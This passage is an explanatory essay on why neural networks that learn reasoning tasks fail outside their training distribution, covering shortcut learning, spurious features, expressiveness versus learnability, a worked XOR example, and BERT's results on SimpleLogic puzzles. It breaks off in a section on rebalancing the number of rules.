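# Spurious features, easier subproblems and the brittleness of learned reasoning systems

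## What needs explaining, and the rival explanations

Neural networks that learn a reasoning task from examples often score close to 100% on test examples but fail on other examples of the same task. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports this for BERT, a language model. After training on small logic puzzles, BERT correctly answered more than 95% of new puzzles from the same generator at every level of difficulty, but only 57% of the hardest puzzles from a second generator. The same rules of logic apply to both sets, and each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Similar failures occur in arithmetic, path-finding, medical imaging and the board game Go.

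A program that applied the rules step by step would do equally well on both sets of puzzles, so BERT must have learned some other method. The scores alone do not show which method it learned, or why training failed to produce the right one. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which are easy to confuse.

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The input enters as a list of numbers. A layer multiplies these by some of the weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's result is the output. The architecture, which a researcher fixes in advance, is the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect.

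Most current language models use the transformer architecture, whose characteristic operation is attention. In an attention layer, each position in the input (a word, say) collects a weighted average of information from the other positions, with weights that the layer computes from the positions' content. Each layer performs a fixed number of sequential steps, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps the network can carry out before it has to answer.

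Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs on some training examples are from the right answers. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. It is guided only by the right answers, not by the researcher's idea of how to solve the task, unless the researcher builds that idea into the examples, the loss or the architecture.

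The examples come from a training distribution, meaning the source that produces them and how often it produces each kind. The source might be a puzzle generator with particular settings or a single hospital's archive of X-rays. Researchers usually hold back some examples from the same source as a test set. Testing on these can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training examples, but it reveals few other problems.

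In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort these pictures in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work equally well on new pictures from the same source, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because the network had learned to go by position.

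"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" argued that many of these failures were cases of the same problem, shortcut learning. Researchers in different fields were then describing them under different names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic, read and keep track of the calendar, and gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the horse's apparent abilities in his 1907 book *Clever Hans*.

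Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. With number cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, against 29 out of 31 when the two men knew the sum. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

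Hans was watching his questioners' movements. They bent forward a little to look at his hoof, and when the taps reached the right number they jerked their heads up, so slightly that most onlookers never noticed. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could give it at a wrong number. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

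The blinders nearly led to the wrong conclusion. The first pair von Osten supplied was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials with the less reliable coverings, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He answered correctly in 72% of those 39. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse didn't need visual signs. Researchers can make the same mistake with a dataset if they have only partly removed a cue.

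Geirhos and colleagues concluded from cases like this in animal psychology that we should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score just as well. This rule seems right as a starting point, but it does not help to identify the shortcut, and it leaves aside the possibility that the network could not have done any better.

### The explanations

The intended solution of a task is the method that gives the right answer on every instance, such as following the rules of logic step by step. A shortcut is any other learned method that scores well in training. It may rely on a spurious feature or on an easier subproblem.

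A spurious feature is a property of the input that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The questioner's posture and the position of the stars were both spurious features. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) distinguishes superficial features from structural ones. A network can read superficial features, such as word counts, almost directly from the input, but it needs some computation to recover structural features, such as how the rules in a logic puzzle connect to one another. A researcher can list and check every word count, but structural features are much harder to list.

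An easier subproblem is a part of the task that a simpler method solves correctly. The method may solve only the easy instances. If nearly all the training puzzles need only one or two steps, a network that can manage two steps will do well. It may instead solve the easy parts of every answer. In a path-finding task from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), only the choice of the first step needs planning, because each later step follows from the one before. The networks trained on this task learned the later steps but failed at the first. Or the method may work only in common situations, as when a game program plays well in the positions that usually arise but badly in a rare type. Average scores hide such gaps. If 95% of yes-or-no questions are easy, a network that solves all of those and guesses on the rest will score about 97.5%.

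A different explanation is lack of expressiveness. The expressiveness of an architecture is the set of functions it can compute with some choice of weights. The architecture can express the intended solution if, for some weights θ, its output f(x; θ) is right for every input x. If no such weights exist, no training data will produce that solution. For example, a network may have too few layers for a long chain of deductions.

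Finally, training may fail to find suitable weights even when they exist, which is a problem of learnability. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) use parity as their standard example, the problem of determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Transformers can express parity, yet they consistently fail to learn it. Kövér and colleagues proved that the weights for parity and similar functions occupy such a small region that random starting weights almost surely miss it. This explanation does not depend on a misleading cue in the data.

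More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Relying on a spurious feature or an easier subproblem can stop a network from learning a solution that its architecture can express, because once a simple cue has removed most of the loss, little error remains to drive further learning. So "the network failed to learn an expressible solution" often describes the outcome without identifying the cause.

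A limit on expressiveness can also push training towards a shortcut. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to judge whether a path joins two points of a graph. Some of the training graphs had paths too long for the architecture to follow. Those graphs strengthened a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has, and the trained network then failed even on graphs the architecture could handle. All four explanations apply to a case like this to some extent, and the useful question is how much each contributes.

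Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. They list three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy until the distribution shifts, a feature whose link with the answer is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. Their own definition compares two features by how strongly the network wrongly follows each when they conflict. They prove that, if a fully correct feature exists, any network with accuracy above zero and below 100% has some shortcut feature relative to it. This definition is too broad to tell the rival explanations apart, because a network that fails because it has too few layers would count as a case of shortcut learning, as would one that follows a cue.

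### What success and failure prove

If a trained network is right on every instance of a task, its architecture can express the task, because the trained weights are an example. A score of 99% on a test set shows only that the architecture can express a function that gives the right answer on most of those examples.

A network's failure to learn a task does not prove anything about its expressiveness, because training may have missed weights that solve the task. Ten more failed runs would be evidence about learnability under those training conditions, but they would not rule out such weights. Similarly, Pfungst's experiments showed that the horse Hans could not add, but they could not establish this for all horses.

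A researcher can prove that weights implementing an algorithm exist by constructing them. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) do this in *Mind The Gap* with a technique they call neural compilation, which translates an ordinary algorithm directly into a network's weights. Such weights show that the network can express the algorithm on the inputs the construction covers, but not that gradient descent would ever reach them. Zhang and colleagues note the same limitation of the weights they constructed for BERT.

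Proving that an architecture cannot express a task is harder, since the proof has to cover every choice of weights. The result also holds only under the proof's assumptions, and a small change to them can invalidate it. For example, transformers include a normalisation step, where programmers usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that if this constant is above zero, their transformers cannot classify arbitrarily long strings with a fixed margin of confidence, unless the answer is the same for every string. Setting the constant to zero removes that particular barrier. A theorem about arbitrarily long strings also doesn't establish what a given network can do with strings of 40 digits.

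### Six tests

Six kinds of experiment can help distinguish the explanations. One is rebalancing, which means resampling or editing data so that a given feature no longer predicts the answer. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone applies. The last column covers solutions that training misses for some reason other than a shortcut.

| Test | Spurious feature | Easier subproblem | Lack of expressiveness | Expressible, but training misses it |
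|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the weights by hand | No prediction | No prediction | No weights solve the full task | Some weights solve it |
| Rebalance a feature, or set it against the answer | Errors follow the feature; retraining on rebalanced data helps | Little change if difficulty stays the same | Retraining gives no full solution | Little change |
| Sort scores by difficulty | Errors gather where the feature misleads, at any difficulty | High on easy cases, sharp drop on hard ones | Drop at a limit that theory predicts | Low throughout, or no fixed pattern |
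| Change data or supervision, keep the architecture | Helps if the feature stops predicting the answer | Helps if the hard cases or parts count for more | Never gives the full solution | May help |
| Change the architecture, keep the data | Same failure, unless the new architecture cannot use the feature | Same failure in most architectures | Only a more expressive architecture helps | May help without any gain in expressiveness |
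| Inspect the internals | Output depends on the feature | Working steps for the easy part only | Correct steps up to the limit, or an approximation | No trace of the intended steps |

In practice, rebalancing one feature leaves all the others in place, so a retrained network that does no better may have moved to another cue. Vompa and Tammet built pairs of nearly identical logic puzzles with opposite answers. When they also changed the training objective, training on the pairs raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 7 percentage points on puzzles that were no larger than those in training but came from a different generator. Without that change, the pairs had no measurable effect. A test in which the feature points to the wrong answer is usually easier to interpret, because it needs no retraining. Geirhos and colleagues recommend images of this type, such as a cat with the skin texture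 of an elephant, which standard image networks label an elephant.

Sorting by difficulty requires a measure of difficulty, which can itself correlate with the answer. Vompa and Tammet point out that when researchers balance unprovable puzzles by one measure of depth, the puzzles can remain mostly shallow by another, so that depth becomes a spurious feature. An easier subproblem and a lack of expressiveness also both lead to a drop in performance on hard cases. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the number of layers, which should move a limit of expressiveness, or the training data, which should move the boundary of an easier subproblem.

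Apart from hand-set weights, the strongest evidence against lack of expressiveness as the explanation is that the same architecture can learn the task when the data or the supervision changes. Ye and colleagues changed the data by leaving out graphs that the network could not handle. Bachmann and Nagarajan changed the supervision. Language models are ordinarily trained to predict the next piece of an answer while being shown the correct beginning. When Bachmann and Nagarajan withheld the correct beginning, their networks learned the path-finding task in some settings.

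Chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, complicates this test. Training a model to write these steps changes the supervision, but the steps also give the model more computation, which lets it express functions it cannot express in a single pass. If the model then succeeds, either change could be responsible. Ye and colleagues excluded chain of thought from their experiments to study only what the base architecture learns.

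A change of architecture is also ambiguous, because it can alter both what a network can express and what it learns easily. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every place in a picture, could not have sorted the stars and moons by position. Switching to one would have fixed the failure, even though the original network may well have been able to express a rule based on shape. It is more informative when different architectures fail in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same failure in transformers and in Mamba, which works on a quite different principle, and this points towards the training method. Adding layers did not fix the failure in Ye and colleagues' networks either.

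Even with data and architecture fixed, the details of gradient descent can affect which features a network relies on. In experiments on coloured digits by Li and colleagues, networks learned colour early in training and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced their reliance on colour. A single training run is therefore weak evidence for any row of the table.

Inspecting a network's internals can in principle show its method directly. Saldyt and Kambhampati separate effectiveness, how often the outputs are right, from faithfulness, how closely the internal steps resemble those of the intended algorithm. They use hand-set weights as a reference for the learned ones. But several algorithms can solve the same task, and the hand-set weights represent only one, so a mismatch does not show that the network uses a shortcut. Reading an intermediate result, such as "this statement is proved",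 out of a layer does not settle the matter either, because the network might compute that result without using it. To find out, the researcher has to alter the result inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

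## An XOR problem with a misleading extra feature

A problem with three inputs is enough to show how a model can learn a shortcut. Each input is either +1 or −1, and the first two are independent and equally likely to take either value. The label is their product, y = x₁x₂, so it is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. Up to a change of sign, this is the logical operation XOR (exclusive or), the two-input case of parity. The third input, x₃, equals the label in 90% of training examples. The intended solution is to multiply x₁ by x₂, and x₃ is a spurious feature.

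A very small network can express the intended solution. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, write down weights for a single hidden layer of four ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so two of them together give an absolute value, |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The product is then

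x₁x₂ = ½(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|).

These weights ignore x₃ and give the correct output for every input. So if a network with at least four such units fails on this problem, the cause can't be a lack of expressiveness.

### The first steps of training

The network outputs f(x), and a positive output means the answer +1. The usual loss for such tasks is cross-entropy, which for one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y·f(x) is the margin. The margin is positive when the network's answer is right, and it grows with the network's confidence in the right answer. Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m). At the start of training all outputs are close to zero, so this factor is about ½ for every example.

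The first step therefore depends on the average product of each input with the label. For x₁, the product y·x₁ equals x₁x₂x₁ = x₂, which averages 0. Similarly, y·x₂ equals x₁, which also averages 0. For x₃, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the output were a weighted sum of the three inputs, a first step of size η would add 0.4η to the weight on x₃ and leave the other two weights unchanged.

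A weighted sum cannot represent the product of x₁ and x₂, but hidden units get a weak push towards it during training. A unit with a small positive weight on x₂ is active more often when x₂ is +1, so x₂ averages above zero over the examples that activate it. This gives the unit's weight on x₁ a slight push. The push on each true input's weight depends on the unit's weight on the other, and both weights start out tiny. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a version with d inputs, all but three of them pure noise. The initial push towards the true rule is then smaller than the push towards x₃ by a factor of roughly √d. Both features grow exponentially at first, but x₃ has a large head start.

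### What remains once the network uses the cue

Suppose the network now makes the best possible use of x₃ and ignores everything else. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, show that its output is then log(0.9/0.1) × x₃, or about 2.2x₃. The two groups of examples now pull on the weights very differently:

| | x₃ agrees with the label | x₃ disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples | 0.9 | 0.1 |
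| Margin m | +2.2 | −2.2 |
| Pull per example, 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total pull of the group | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The two groups' gradients cancel on the weight for x₃, so that weight stops changing. The product x₁x₂ is right in both groups, so their gradients towards it add up to 0.18. Without x₃ the total would be 0.5, so learning to use the cue has cut the gradient towards the true rule to 36% of its normal size. Qiu and colleagues' general formula for this fraction is 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. At 99% agreement, the fraction is about 4%.

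The examples where x₃ disagrees with the label are a tenth of the data but contribute half of the remaining gradient. They are also the only examples on which the two rules differ. If x₃ always agreed with the label, q would be 1 and the gradient would fall towards zero.

On this calculation, the cue slows the learning of the true rule but does not stop it. This matches Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which used similar but harder features and drew fresh examples at every step. Even at 99% agreement, their network eventually learned the true rule perfectly. The time this took hardly changed as the cue grew stronger, up to a threshold, and then rose steeply.

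### The 2026 theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze the XOR problem over a whole training run. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and stochastic gradient descent adjusts both layers at once, estimating each step from a random batch of new examples. Earlier work had shown that, without a spurious feature, such a network learns XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that with the spurious feature x₃, the network follows x₃, so after about as many steps its accuracy tends to 100% on examples where x₃ agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees.

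The proof divides training into phases. In a short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on x₃ comes to match the sign of its output-layer weight. The weight on x₃ then grows exponentially until x₃ alone determines nearly every answer. For most of the remaining training, the margins on the agreeing examples are large, so the weight on x₃ grows more slowly. The growth of the true feature shrinks exponentially with those margins.

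The theorem requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink to zero faster than 1/log d as d grows. This is a strong assumption, and a fixed share of 10% does not satisfy it. The early part of the proof, in which x₃ takes over, still holds for a fixed share, but the later part does not. With enough disagreeing examples, the weight on x₃ overshoots the point where the two groups balance and then shrinks, which lets the true feature grow.

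The effect of a fixed share of disagreeing examples is known mainly from simulations with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units. In a run with a 10% share, the true feature stayed suppressed while the weights on x₃ kept growing. With larger shares, several hidden units learned the true rule after about 500 steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar also solve a simplified model of a single unit, in which the true feature always overtakes x₃ eventually. By their formula, cutting the share from 10% to 1% makes this take more than four times as long. There is still no proof for the full network.

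Learning the true rule does not make the network stop using the cue. In both these simulations and Qiu and colleagues' experiments, some hidden units carried the true feature and others the spurious one, and the spurious units persisted. Qiu and colleagues explain that while the network's confidence in the true rule is finite, keeping some weight on the cue still lowers the loss slightly. They reduced the network's reliance on the cue by retraining only the last layer on balanced data. So a network that fails when the cue misleads may still have learned the true rule internally, and the failure alone does not show which layer caused it.

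### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Two older ideas largely overlap with this one. The first is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs if it uses that feature alone. By this measure x₃ is simpler than the product, because it needs only one straight piece.

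In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to identify the correct label. Several standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their answers, although one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Another experiment is closer to the XOR problem because its simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complex features allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of training examples. The networks were therefore expressive enough to use the complex features and had enough data to learn them when the simple feature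 was absent.

The bias may not always be this extreme. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different method to identify a network's most important features in the digits and photographs task, and finds networks that do use the photographs. The cause of the bias is also uncertain. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks learn differences between the class averages first and correlations between inputs later. The XOR problem fits this order, because the average of x₃ differs between the classes, while for x₁ and x₂ only their correlation does. But the paper also suggests that the real bias may be towards patterns that are frequent in the data. The XOR problem can't distinguish between these explanations, because the combination "x₃ = +1, y = +1" is also more frequent, making up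 45% of the examples, while each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ makes up only 25%.

Gradient starvation explains why other features do not catch up with the one that simplicity bias favours. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features reduce the gradient available for learning rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) generalised it to cases where one feature is enough to classify an example correctly, so that the example contributes little gradient for learning any other. Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a linearised network with two coupled features of unequal strength.

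The paper's simplest demonstration uses two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard regularisation did not help. With the same data and architecture, penalising large outputs helped because it kept the margins from growing so large that the gradient vanished.

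### When training reaches the general rule

In the XOR calculation, disagreeing examples eventually push the network to the true rule, but only if it keeps seeing new examples. With a fixed training set, the network can memorise the exceptions instead. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input determined the label exactly. Another, the misleading cue, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40% on new examples in which the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the cue for most training examples and the noise inputs to memorise the exceptions.

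The true rule in this experiment was as simple as the cue, since each needed only one input. The model relied on the cue because it was the larger input. A large input needs only a small weight, and gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards solutions with small weights. Puli and colleagues reduced this reliance with losses that penalise margins beyond a set level. Noise can also favour a cue. Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to images of coloured digits increased the network's reliance on colour.

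Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how much data a learner needs before it stops relying on a shortcut. They treat learning as compression, in which the best rule is the one that needs the fewest bits in total to describe the rule and to record the labels given its predictions. In the XOR problem, recording the labels takes about 0.47 bits per example with x₃ and none with the product. If the product took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would become the better rule after about 2,100 examples, or about 12,400 if x₃ agreed with the label 99% of the time. In tests on coloured digits, networks switched features roughly as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data can do harm, because it can lead the learner to adopt complicated cues that hold only in the training environments.

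I think the main weakness of the compression account here is that it leaves out how long training lasts. In one version of the XOR theorem, the network trains on far larger batches, and therefore far more examples, than it would need to learn XOR without the extra feature. After about the same number of steps, it still has not learned XOR.

More varied data can help even when the shortcut is right on every training example. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a copying task for transformers. A trigger token appears twice in a sequence of tokens (words or other symbols), and the network has to output the token that followed the trigger the first time. One solution is an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. But in the training sequences, the number of irrelevant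 tokens before the first trigger always equaled the number between the two triggers. The answer was therefore always in the middle of the sequence, so a network could copy from that position without looking for the trigger.

The positional shortcut is really a collection of separate rules: from position 9 copy position 5, from position 11 copy position 6, and so on. Each stretch length strengthens only one of them, whereas every length strengthens the induction head. Kawata and colleagues measure diversity with the ratio

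R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the probability of a stretch of length ℓ. If all stretches have the same length, R is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally likely, it is about 0.27. Kawata and colleagues prove that when R is low enough, the trained transformer also gives the right answer when the two stretches differ in length, and that when R is too high it fails on some such sequences. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens, because each trigger gets only a share of the signal for the induction head.

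Unlike rebalancing, varying the data leaves the position a perfect predictor of the answer and only makes the shortcut harder to learn than the general rule. The proof covers a single-layer transformer that receives each token together with the one before it, because an induction head normally needs two layers. It also allows only one large gradient step for each of two weight matrices, so it shows which mechanism is learned at the start of training but does not show that a network would later switch from one to the other. In experiments with an ordinary three-layer transformer and full training, more varied lengths again led to the general rule, though the transition was less sharp.

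## Logic puzzles whose surface statistics give away the answer

Researchers add the misleading input to the XOR problem on purpose, but logic puzzles can contain misleading cues even when a program samples the puzzles at random and computes every answer correctly. The best-studied example is the set of puzzles on which BERT scored above 95% and then 57%.

Those experiments responded to *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), which claimed that transformers can learn to reason over rules. Clark and his colleagues trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on short texts of facts and rules in simple English. In one text, Bob is big, big people are rough and rough people are green, and the network had to judge whether Bob is green. After training on questions that needed at most three reasoning steps, it scored 99.3% on new questions of the same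 kind and 97.6% on questions that needed five.

Clark and colleagues claimed only that the network reproduces a formal reasoner's answers, and left open whether it reasons. When they deleted a sentence that a proof depended on, the correct answer changed from true to false, but the network's answer changed only 81% of the time. On their hardest set of questions about electrical circuits, a network trained on questions that took up to five steps scored 76.7%, while one trained on questions that took at most one step scored 97.5%. They traced almost all the errors to a type of question their generator rarely produced.

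*Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) later built harder puzzles in the same rule language. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the puzzles simple and varied how they sampled them.

### SimpleLogic and forward chaining

Zhang and colleagues call their set of puzzles SimpleLogic. Each puzzle consists of facts, if-then rules and a query. A rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion. The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and has at most four times as many rules as adjectives. The ordinary meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answer, so "If proud, then quaint" can be a rule.

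Forward chaining is a standard method for solving such puzzles. It keeps a list of proved statements, which at first contains only the facts. In each round, it finds every rule whose conditions are all on the list and adds the conclusions of those rules. It stops when a round adds nothing new. Here is a cut-down version of one of the puzzles, with five of its more than 60 rules:

- Facts: Alice is lonely. Alice is tender.
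- Rules: If lonely, then tame. If tender, then homely. If tame, then friendly. If friendly, then dull. If dull and mean, then elegant.

The first round adds "tame" and "homely", the second adds "friendly" and the third adds "dull". The fourth adds nothing, because the last rule also requires "mean", which is not on the list. So "Alice is dull" is true and "Alice is elegant" is false.

The depth of a provable query is the number of rounds needed to reach it, so "dull" has depth three. For an unprovable query, Zhang and colleagues define depth as how far a search backwards from the query must go before every possible proof has failed. Depths in SimpleLogic range from 0 to 6.

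### A BERT with hand-set weights

To prove that BERT can express forward chaining, Zhang and colleagues wrote down weights that implement it in the standard 12-layer version. The first layer converts the text into a convenient format, each of the next ten carries out one round of forward chaining, and the last reads off the answer. This network solved every SimpleLogic puzzle up to depth 10.

The network stores each rule at one position as four blocks of 64 numbers, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. In each block, 63 numbers identify the adjective, and the last is 1 if the network has proved the statement and 0 otherwise. A rule with fewer than three conditions gets dummy conditions that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule with only dummy conditions.

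Each round begins with attention. For every condition of every rule, an attention head searches the conclusions of all the rules for the same adjective, gives priority to proved ones, and copies the 1 or 0 it finds. Attention computes a weighted average, so the copy is slightly inexact, but the chosen weights guarantee a value between 0.8 and 1 for a proved condition and between 0 and 0.2 for an unproved one. The layer then combines the three values a, b and c into a new value for the rule's conclusion:

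10 × [ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)].

If all three conditions are proved, the sum is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. If even one is unproved, the sum is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the formula gives 0, so the layer marks a conclusion as proved only when all its conditions are proved.

Complexity theory limits what a network with a fixed number of layers can do on arbitrarily deep puzzles, but six-step puzzles are well within BERT's capacity. Any failure of a trained BERT on SimpleLogic must therefore have another cause.

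### Two ways to sample the same puzzles

Choosing puzzles uniformly at random would not work well, because large puzzles so outnumber small ones that more than 99.99% of the sample would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two other generators.

Rule-Priority first picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, so that small and large puzzles are both common. It then draws the facts, rules and query at random and computes the answer by forward chaining. Label-Priority instead starts by randomly labeling each statement true or false, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. It also arranges the statements in levels and gives each statement above the lowest level a rule whose conditions come from the level below.

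For example, a puzzle might have six statements A to F, the facts B and C, and the rules "if A and B, then D", "if B, then E" and "if B and C, then F". Rule-Priority could draw these facts and rules and then compute that B, C, E and F are true. Label-Priority could first label these four true and A and D false, and then happen to draw the same facts and rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, both generators can produce every puzzle in SimpleLogic, but with different frequencies.

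They trained BERT on hundreds of thousands of puzzles, with equal numbers at each depth. The table gives its accuracy in percent on new puzzles by depth:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
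| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Variant of Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The variant in the last row differs from Label-Priority only in that its statements tend to have more alternative proofs. Training on both generators therefore did not produce a method that works on a third, very similar generator. Zhang and colleagues report similar failures for T5, another transformer.

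The network trained on Rule-Priority still scored 99.3% on Label-Priority puzzles of depth 2. A cue such as the number of rules seems unlikely to explain that score, so the network probably carries out the first few steps more or less correctly. Its accuracy drops as the puzzles get deeper, as one would expect if it had learned to solve an easier subproblem.

By contrast, the network trained on Label-Priority was close to guessing on Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 2 and did better on deeper ones. A likely reason is that fewer of the deeper puzzles are provable. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024), which repeated the experiments on the same puzzles, reports that about 80% of Rule-Priority test puzzles are provable at depth 0 but only 24% at depth 6. A program that always answered "false" would therefore score 76% at depth 6, more than this BERT did. Accuracy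 may rise only because the network answers "false" more often on deeper puzzles. The imbalance also makes the 95.5% in the first row less impressive than a comparison with 50% suggests.

The repeat experiments gave the same overall pattern, but some figures differed a lot from the originals despite identical settings, so single entries in the table deserve little weight. For example, the network trained on Label-Priority scored 92.5% on Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found 66.9%.

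### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a puzzle never invalidates an existing proof, because every step remains valid. Logicians call this property monotonicity. An extra rule can also create new proofs, so if a generator draws rules and queries at random, puzzles with more rules will tend to have more provable queries.

The number of rules in a puzzle can greatly change the chance that its query is provable. Suppose a puzzle has ten adjectives, three of them facts, and the query is not a fact. Each rule has one condition and one conclusion, which are different adjectives drawn at random. The chance that a given rule leads straight from a fact to the query is 1/10 × 3/9 = 1/30. With r rules, the chance of at least one such rule is 1 − (29/30)^r, which is about 29% for 10 rules and 74% for 40. Counting proofs that use more than one rule raises both figures.

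In the Rule-Priority data, 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules are provable, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Zhang and colleagues found that puzzles with more rules are also more likely to be provable in Label-Priority and in uniform samples, though the relationship is not exactly the same. They expect this correlation in any dataset not deliberately designed to exclude it.

That expectation goes a little too far, because it depends on how the generator picks the query. *To See the Unseen* (2026) uses puzzles similar to Rule-Priority but picks a provable query half the time. If a set of facts and rules makes some statements provable and others not, the answer is then equally likely to be true or false, so the facts and rules alone can't predict it. Clark and colleagues similarly asked equal numbers of true and false questions about each text. Neither design removes cues that involve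 the query itself, such as how many rules have it as their conclusion. Selecting puzzles by depth afterwards can also bring back cues in the facts and rules.

### Rebalancing the number of rules

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used the number of rules by rebalancing the Rule-Priority data. For each number of rules, they discarded enough puzzles with the more common answer to leave equal numbers of true and false answers.

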